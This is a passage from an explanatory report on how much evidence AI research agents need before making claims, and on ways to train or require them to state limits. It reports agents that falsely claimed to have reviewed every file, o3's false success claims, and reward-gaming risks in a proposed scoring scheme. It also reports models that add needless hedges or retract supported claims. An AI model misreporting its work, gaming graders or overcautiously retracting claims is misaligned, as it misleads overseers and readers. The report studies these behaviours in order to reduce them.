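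Suppose the invented recipe B has an advantage of 1.2 points at 150 million weights and 0.9 points at 600 million. A straight line through these points drops 0.3 points with each fourfold increase in size, so the advantage would be 0.3 points at 9.6 billion weights and zero at 38 billion. But the advantage may shrink by a quarter each time, in which case it would be 0.5 points at 9.6 billion and never reach zero. Or it may vanish suddenly once a model can handle the hard examples without preparation. All three curves fit both points exactly. A line has two unknowns, its height and its slope, so two sizes are enough to determine it but leave no data to test it.

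A third model size lets the agent test whether the advantage follows a straight line across sizes, but the test is weak. Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and the agent trains each recipe eight times at each size. Each measured advantage then has a standard error of 0.5 points. To check for a bend, the agent adds the first and last advantages and subtracts twice the middle one. If the trend is straight, the result should be zero apart from noise, with a standard error of √6 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 points. The agent would therefore notice a bend only if it were about 2.4 points (two standard errors) or more, which is twice the advantage being studied. More sizes or more seeds at each size would make the test stronger.

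Prediction error also grows with distance from the measured sizes. If the agent draws a line through the results for the two smaller sizes and extends it to 9.6 billion weights, the standard error of the prediction is √13 × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 points. The predicted advantage is 0.3 points, so the interval runs from about −3 to 4 points, even assuming that the advantage follows a line.

A trend that fits four or five model sizes supports a claim about the sizes in between. Beyond that range, it supports a conditional claim, such as a estimate of the advantage at 10 billion weights if the pattern continues. The agent can strengthen this claim with a held-out test, by writing down the prediction before training one larger model with each recipe and then comparing the result with the prediction. The test works only if the noise at the larger size is small enough to reveal a wrong prediction. Both recipes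 also need retuning at every size, as the dispute over Muon showed.

Model families are more like datasets than model sizes, because they have no natural order. Three sizes of Qwen, for example, count as one family. The dataset formula applies to families in principle, but there are few to sample, and many share training data and designs.

### One agent's analysis is one draw

The calculations so far take the agent's analysis as given. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 copies of Claude Code received the same six questions and the same trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed between 2015 and 2024. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6 percent a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 5 percent a year.

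The price of the fund roughly doubled in that time, so both answers are correct. But "trading volume rose" is a general claim based on one measure, and someone who reads only one report would not know that another agent had reached the opposite conclusion. When the instructions defined the measure exactly, as they did for the gap between buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found a decline and most of their estimates were close together.

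In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified the quantity to estimate and still found conflicting answers. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with agents built on four models, and a separate AI auditor accepted 3,303 as valid. Even among these, estimates of how television news relates to political consistency ranged from negative to positive. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as which variables to adjust for and whether to combine survey years.

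The instructions also affected the agents' conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to keep searching for support. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two groups. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

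These choices add a term, σ_a²/A, to the variance, where σ_a is the spread between analyses and A is the number of independent ones. More data does not shrink σ_a, and an agent that analyzes the data only once cannot detect it. Human researchers have the same problem. In an earlier finance study that Gao and Xiao describe, the middle half of 164 teams' estimates spanned about one team's standard error. If the estimates followed a bell curve, the total uncertainty would be about a quarter larger than any team reported.

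Copies of one model are not fully independent analysts. In Gao and Xiao's study, all 50 agents built on Opus 4.6 chose the same statistic to judge whether the market had become more efficient, while 87 of the 100 built on Sonnet 4.6 chose another. Agents that read one another's work are even less independent. After Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five highest-rated reports, 91 percent switched their measure of trading volume, many from dollars to shares and many from shares to dollars. Estimates within several groups became almost identical, but largely through imitation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

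Both studies used financial or social data, not training runs. An agent that runs machine-learning experiments makes comparable choices, such as which scoring rule to use, how long to tune the baseline and when to stop training. Neither study shows how much the agent's conclusions would vary with those choices.

### Screening first, then confirming

Few projects have enough compute to run 99 seeds. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one GPU. If researchers had to replicate every idea to this standard, they would test very few ideas.

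But an agent needs strong evidence only for the claims in its write-up. It can try many ideas once, keep the best few, and confirm those with fresh seeds. Suppose it has 50 ideas and wants to detect gains as large as σ. It runs each idea once, then trains the best five and the baseline 24 times each, for a total of 194 runs. A single comparison would need only 16 runs each, but five comparisons give five chances of a false alarm, so each has to pass a stricter test, as Colas and colleagues recommend. Testing all 50 ideas to the same overall standard would take 35 runs for each idea and for the baseline, or 1,785 in total.

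Screening finds large gains but misses many small ones, so an agent should not report that the rejected ideas don't work. If the other 49 ideas are useless, one with a true gain of 1σ reaches the top five in a single round only about 38 percent of the time. The figure is about 75 percent for a gain of 2σ and about 95 percent for 3σ. Screening fails altogether when differences are tiny compared with the noise. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found that one attempt per task picked the better of two candidate sets of instructions 49.7 percent of the time, no better than chance.

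When a version is selected for its high score, the runs used to confirm it have to exclude the one that got it selected. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) presents a system that learns to detect medical deepfakes over 20 rounds. One version had the best single result, 87.0, but scored 76.5 and 74.5 on two fresh seeds. The paper averages all three runs to get 79.3 and concludes that this version is no better than a control without learning. The conclusion holds, but the fresh runs alone average 75.5, about 4 points below the control. Two runs that differ by 5 points are also far too little evidence for the paper's claim that another version is a "genuine improvement" of 4.5 points.

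Agents can also learn more from the same number of training runs. Bouthillier and colleagues tuned a method once, then varied the initial weights, the data split and all other sources of chance together in every run. This estimated the method's average performance much better than varying the initial weights alone.

For small models, the whole procedure is practical. Reveron-Fonseca began with three seeds, repeated the comparison with 30, and then used fresh seeds on a set of maps that stayed sealed until the analysis plan was fixed. All 188 runs took about 30 hours on one laptop. A second analysis is even cheaper, at about $3.50 per agent for each stage of the trading study. When one training run costs millions of dollars, nobody will repeat it 16 times, but a paper can still make the narrower claim at no extra cost.

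### Minimum breadth for each type of claim

No source cited here gives a complete list of minimums. Those below are inferences from the formulas and cases above, and some, such as five seeds or four sizes, are judgment calls. They assume a well-tuned baseline and runs that were not used to choose the method. An agent that cannot run enough experiments to support a claim can usually make a narrower one.

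| Claim | Minimum breadth |
|---|---|
| "B can reach this score" | One checked run |
| "This trained model beats that one on this benchmark" | One training run of each, with enough test questions or evaluation seeds to exceed the noise of testing |
| "B beats A on this dataset with this model" | 16 × (σ/δ)² seeds per method, and never fewer than five |
| "B and A are equally good" | A stated margin m and 17 × (σ/m)² seeds per method |
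| "B beats A on these ten benchmarks" | Enough seeds to make σ_s/√(D × S) small compared with the gain |
| "B beats A on reading comprehension" | At least ten datasets from different sources, chosen before the results, and more if the gain is smaller than σ_d |
| "B beats A from 150 million to 10 billion weights" | At least four sizes across the range, with both methods retuned at each |
| "B will beat A in larger models" | The same, plus a correct prediction for one larger size, and still only as a conditional claim |
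| "B beats A in language models" | The breadth for datasets and sizes, repeated in several families from different developers |
| "B works because of X" | Experiments that add or remove X alone, since replication does not test the explanation |
| "The data show that X rose" | Several independent analyses, with different reasonable measures and more than one model as analyst |
| "No method of this kind works" | No number of failed attempts is enough without a proof; list the methods tried and the smallest gain the tests could detect |

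## Whether agents can be trained or required to state the limits of their claims

Narrowing a claim takes far less compute than running more seeds. To do it properly, an agent has to recognize the limits of its evidence, state them, and narrow the title, abstract and main conclusion to match. An agent with one of these abilities may lack the others. For example, it may know that it used one dataset and say so in a limitations section, but still claim in the abstract that its method improves language models.

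### Where current agents fall short

Agents often recognize the flaws in their own work when they are required to review it, as the self-reviews in the study by Fei and colleagues showed. They are less reliable at stating limits in the report itself, and least reliable in the headline. Fei and colleagues call a self-review "just more text" because nothing in the system makes the agent revise the report afterwards.

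Some limits are also harder to know than others. An agent can look up the number of seeds in a configuration file. But to realize that a dataset is unusual, perhaps because most of its answers are in the opening paragraph, it has to think of a possibility it never tested. Fei and colleagues argue that outside software can't make up for an agent's failure to consider other hypotheses, because its logs then contain no rival explanation for a program to find. Their judge marked a lack of skepticism in 39 percent of runs.

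### Asking agents to be careful

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but general instructions seem to work poorly. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made the claims in summaries broader. Singha Roy and colleagues had more success with specific instructions to match claims to the evidence, but they tested reports about other people's research, not papers about an agent's own experiments.

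In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to state the scope of their review. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80 percent of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files.

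These are misstatements about work done, not overgeneralizations. They still suggest that instructions may not prevent overgeneralization, because an agent's log records which files it opened, and that should be easier to report than how far a result extends. The rates may be unusually high, since Smyth and colleagues designed large, scattered file collections after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably.

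### Rules in the surrounding software

Fei and colleagues suggest that if an agent judges a result uninterpretable in its self-review, the system could reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. In their heating and cooling case, the agent would have had to fix the broken baseline or remove the 22.4 percent margin from the abstract. They did not test the idea. One likely weakness is that the same agent writes the review and the report, so it could get its report accepted by reviewing itself more leniently. A separate reviewer would make that harder.

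Safdar and Saadeldin propose tagging each finding with the model size, dataset, training length and type of image augmentation used to establish it. When any of these changes, the software would schedule new tests of the most important findings. Their own agent had carried its settings to a larger model without checking them. They offer the rule as a hypothesis for others to test.

Li proposes that every output state a claim the evidence supports, along with a stronger claim it does not support. For the invented recipes, the pair could read: "B scored higher than A in one run on one dataset. This does not show that B is better with other seeds or on other datasets." Readers would see the limit next to the claim instead of several pages later. The proposal is conceptual, and Li reports no experiment testing it.

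Other systems include similar gates. *NORA* (2026) presents an agent for spatial data science that must trace every quantitative claim to a list of approved claims or to the experiment logs, and mark missing evidence with a placeholder. *ResearchLoop* (2026) describes software that checks claims against an "evidence contract" before admitting them. Neither a rule about quantitative claims nor the number checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built would catch "B improves language models", because it contains no number.

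*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) comes closest to checking scope itself. In its system, ARATest, each claim has a formal declaration that fixes what it compares and which cases it covers. One paper claimed that a measure of the severity of an image classifier's mistakes predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar images better than its ordinary accuracy does. The claim named four datasets, and the reported correlations supported it on all of them. On a fifth dataset the order reversed, with a correlation of 0.582 for the severity measure and 0.980 for ordinary accuracy. ARATest accepts this as a documented boundary because the paper had explicitly excluded the fifth dataset. Without that exclusion, ARATest would have returned the verdict "over_claim".

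Of 243 claims from 33 research records, He and colleagues could connect only 54 to evidence in a form that ARATest could test. It found that 32 held and 8 contradicted the evidence, and it left 14 undecided. Two of the contradictions exposed errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. In another test, ARATest caught all 553 errors that the researchers had planted in results tables, while two language-model judges caught 342 and 319. This result doesn't show how well ARATest detects overbroad claims, because the planted errors were wrong table entries.

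Another obstacle is that the program can find an overclaim only with a result from outside the claim's declared scope, which an agent that tested one dataset doesn't have. ARATest can send another agent to run new experiments, which turns the check into replication. When He and colleagues tried this with six tests on the released code of two papers, four claims held and two tests were inconclusive.

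*StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that keeping records helps. The agent receives a dataset without a question and has to find something worth claiming. The software stores each hypothesis with its rivals, the evidence for and against it, and the current status of the claim. In one example, dyslexic readers lost more accuracy than others when they read faster, but a resampling check was inconclusive. The software recorded the claim as partially supported, and the agent kept its wording cautious.

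A language-model judge scored how well the evidence supported each claim, from 1 to 5, across 40 tasks. The average was 3.76 with the stored records, and fell to 3.11 when the researchers removed the records but left the same information in the conversation. The share of claims that were both well supported and valuable fell from 24.5 to 13.0 percent. A plausible reason is that an agent loses track of weak evidence in a long conversation. However, the support score reflects more than whether a claim is too general, and the data came from fields such as biomedicine and social science, not from machine-learning experiments.

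### Reviewers who can open the files

How well a gate works depends on the quality of the review behind it. The judge that Fei and colleagues built could read the files, and it agreed with human experts more closely than a model that read only the transcript did. Access to the files may not explain the whole difference, because the judge also had a detailed rubric and had to redo weak analyses.

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) had a reviewer agent send feedback to a research agent while it was still working. The reviewer reads the log as it grows and looks for 14 kinds of violation, including inflated contributions and manipulated reporting. When the research agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open until the reviewer has checked the remaining steps, and the research agent then has to deal with any new problems. The 60 runs under this system ended with an average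 of 9.4 violations, compared with 14.9 in 60 ordinary runs of the same agents on the same tasks.

This is good evidence that a review before completion can change what agents hand in. It is weaker evidence about scope, because fabricated citations, misrepresented citations and manipulated reporting account for 198 of the 328 violations that disappeared. The same model, using the same checklist, gave the feedback during the runs and proposed the violations for the final count, so some of the improvement may consist of agents fixing what this particular model tends to flag. A model from another developer verified the final list and searched for omissions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

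Reviewers can also miss when a limit has been removed from a report. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers took 50 claims from each of three research agents and altered half of them to inflate the results. In one example, all three AI auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. Such omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the auditor has no sentence to check against the logs. A form with required fields for seeds, datasets and models might help, since a blank field is easy to see.

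### Training graders and training honesty

A reward model scores another model's output during training. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) describes SciRM, a reward model trained for scientific text. SciRM receives the grading criteria along with the text, so users can change the criteria without retraining it. In a second round of training, it had to reconsider its own grades, with the highest reward for correcting a wrong grade and the largest penalty for changing a correct one.

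The final version averaged 76 percent accuracy across four kinds of task, compared with 67 percent for the small model that Şahinuç and colleagues started from and 74 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. One of the four results is weaker than it looks. SciRM scored 74 percent when judging whether two summaries agreed about a paper's novelty, but 56 of the 76 pairs did agree, so a grader that always answered "they agree" would have scored the same.

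The tasks covered related-work sections, peer reviews, novelty summaries and revisions, and none tested whether a conclusion was too broad. A user could give SciRM a criterion such as "the abstract names every dataset tested", but SciRM would need the experiment's records to apply it. Şahinuç and colleagues leave training writers with SciRM to future work, so its effect on agents' papers is unknown.

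Companies have trained models more directly to admit failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. In the file-review test, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete runs. The training may still have helped, since there is no version of these models without it to compare. But honesty about impossible tasks evidently did not carry over to possible tasks that the models left unfinished.

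OpenAI has also worked on training models to add a "confession", a separate statement of where an answer fell short. Graders reward the confession only for its honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the answer's score. This could make agents better at writing down limits, but it would not by itself narrow their headline claims. An agent could truthfully confess to having used one seed and leave the abstract as broad as before.

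### Whether models can judge evidence

A writer who knows that a result comes from one dataset still has to judge how much that matters. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgment in biology. A model is given a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not. It then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a real experiment that the model hasn't seen. The task is quite similar to predicting whether a gain will hold on a new dataset, although none of the hypotheses concerned machine learning.

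Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the probabilities of hypotheses, half of which were true. Given a true and a false one, they would assign the true one the higher probability about three times in four. But by squared error, neither model did significantly better than answering 50 percent every time.

The models' probabilities were generally too low, yet every model changed them too much after a single result. An untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning first was the worst, with changes about eight times too large. Overreacting to one result is much the same mistake as basing a general claim on one run. A model can still write confidently about a hypothesis to which it assigns too low a probability, so these low probabilities are compatible with overconfident papers.

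Training helped a good deal. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 to minimize the squared error of its predictions, and one version learned to revise them by nearly the right amount. A related version, trained with a different penalty, reached an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. But when they trained that version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept only 26 to 70 percent of the performance, depending on the area. It still gave probabilities of about the right size but was much worse at telling which hypotheses were true. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the part that carried over may be due to their design, since half of the hypotheses were true in every area. The share of an agent's own findings that are true is not fixed in this way.

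Igoe and colleagues also used the trained model to choose experiments. For each candidate, a program estimated how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. The first experiment chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as the first one picked by the best model they asked to choose directly. A research agent with time for one more dataset could choose it in the same way, though they tested the method only on biological data.

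### A training signal for scope

The same score could train research agents to judge how far their findings extend. The following scheme is an illustration, not a tested method.

Suppose the agent finds that recipe B beats recipe A on one dataset. Before it finishes, it states the probability p that B will also beat A on a dataset it has not seen. A separate program then trains both recipes on such a dataset and records y = 1 if the gain holds and y = 0 if it doesn't. The agent's penalty is (p − y)². If half of such gains hold, the average penalties are:

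- for saying 0.9: ½ × (0.9 − 1)² + ½ × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41
- for saying 0.5: ½ × (0.5 − 1)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25

More generally, if a gain holds with probability q, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Once the agent has made its claim, it can reduce only the (p − q)² part of its expected penalty, which is the squared difference between the true probability that the claim holds and the probability the agent states. This term is zero only when the two match, so overstating and understating its confidence both increase the penalty.

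The program needs enough seeds to determine whether a gain holds. If recipe B is truly better or worse than the other recipe by one standard deviation across seeds, a single run of each gets the direction right only about 76 percent of the time. If 80 percent of gains truly hold, single-run tests would find that only about 66 percent do, and the agent would learn to state a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.80.

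The larger problem is that agents choose their own claims. For "B beat A in this run", q is almost 1, so the penalty is almost zero. An honest prediction about new datasets has a penalty of 0.25 if half of the gains hold. An agent trained only to minimize the penalty would therefore report only what happened in its runs.

Chen, Liu and Yang found that one system, OpenEvolve, made safe but nearly worthless claims. Its claims were the best supported in their comparison, scoring 4.78 out of 5 for support, but they scored only 1.44 for the value of its findings. Of its 351 claims, 74 described which data were available or how the files were formatted, and most of the rest were simple associations or summary statistics. Only 4.6 percent scored well on both measures. OpenEvolve had used a judge that looked for non-trivial claims, so adding informativeness to a list of criteria may not be enough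 to prevent trivial ones.

One way to make it count is to give each claim a weight w for how useful it would be if true, and pay the agent

reward = w × (0.25 − (p − y)²)

The agent must not be able to set w itself. An answer of 0.5 always scores zero, and an honest probability q scores w × (q − 0.5)² on average. The weights in this table are invented.

| Claim | Weight | Chance that it holds | Stated probability | Average reward |
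|---|---|---|---|---|
| B beat A in this run | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B beats A on this dataset | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| B beats A on a new dataset | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| B beats A on a new dataset | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B beats A on a new dataset | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.60 |
| B beats A on a new dataset | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

An agent that correctly predicts that the gain will disappear in other settings gets as much credit as one that correctly predicts it will hold. That seems right, because knowing a result's limits is useful.

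The agent could still cheat by picking easy questions. Almost any method beats a broken baseline on every dataset, so whoever sets the weights has to check the baseline. The agent might also enter an honest 0.5 on a form while overstating the result in its abstract. To prevent this, the trainer could show another model only the title and abstract, ask it for the probability, and score the agent on the answer. If "B improves reading comprehension" leads the model to say 0.9, the agent loses points for exaggerating. If the abstract is so hedged that the model says 0.5, the agent gets no points, even when the gain had an 80 percent chance of holding.

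### When agents retreat too far

Agents already hedge too much sometimes. One human reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained about it, and Codex often presented its papers as pilots. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how language models change human researchers' claims. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers written before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each paragraph, without seeing the rest of the paper, so that it would hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the qualifications that the original paragraph did not support. These included doubts that the researchers had not raised, and vague limits such as "the evaluated settings" that don't say which settings.

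OpenAI's GPT-6-astra added by far the most qualifications. Its versions of paragraphs about results contained 1.3 of them per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also retracted 7.9 percent of the researchers' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1 percent. Claude and DeepSeek models added hardly any qualifications. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the text, none added qualifications.

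GPT-6-astra was often right to weaken a claim. Two PhD students checked 58 claims against the full papers, using revisions made after a request that mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students considered 20 of the claims it had changed to be overstated or contradicted by the paper, and they approved all 20 changes. They agreed that four other changes were unnecessary because the paper supported the original claims. One of these claims was a conclusion about how much certain summaries simplify a text. GPT-6-astra replaced it with a statement that the evidence did not establish this, although the paper's readability scores did. Neither student found a case in which it had fully retracted a supported claim.

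So at least one model does change the main claim to reflect a limit, though here it was revising other people's work. The extra hedges were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

The wording of the request made a large difference to how many unsupported qualifications the models added. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many when asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph as when asked for one that would survive review. GPT-6-astra added fewer when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants. This last wording is probably a better instruction for research agents, because it asks them to avoid both understatement and exaggeration.

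Automated reviewers reward hedging. Two AI reviewers rated GPT-6-astra's defensive revisions 1.2 points higher out of 10 than its polished versions of the same paragraphs. To test whether the hedges caused the difference, Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifying phrases from defensive revisions written by four models. The overall score fell by 0.8 points on average. Part of that drop may reflect lost content, because it was larger when the deletions were longer. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's defensive versions harder to read and thought the researchers sounded less certain (3.4 out of 5 instead of 4.4).

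Agents that review and revise their own papers may produce the same effect without an outside reviewer. When Liao and colleagues had each model criticize a paragraph and then revise it, three GPT models retracted between 11 and 25 percent of the researchers' claims after one round. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2 percent. Training an agent to please an AI reviewer that sees only the text would probably make this worse, because that reviewer can't check whether a stated limit is real. A reviewer with access to the logs could reward a specific limit, such as "one seed, one dataset, 150 million weights", and give no credit for a vague one, such as "in the evaluated settings".
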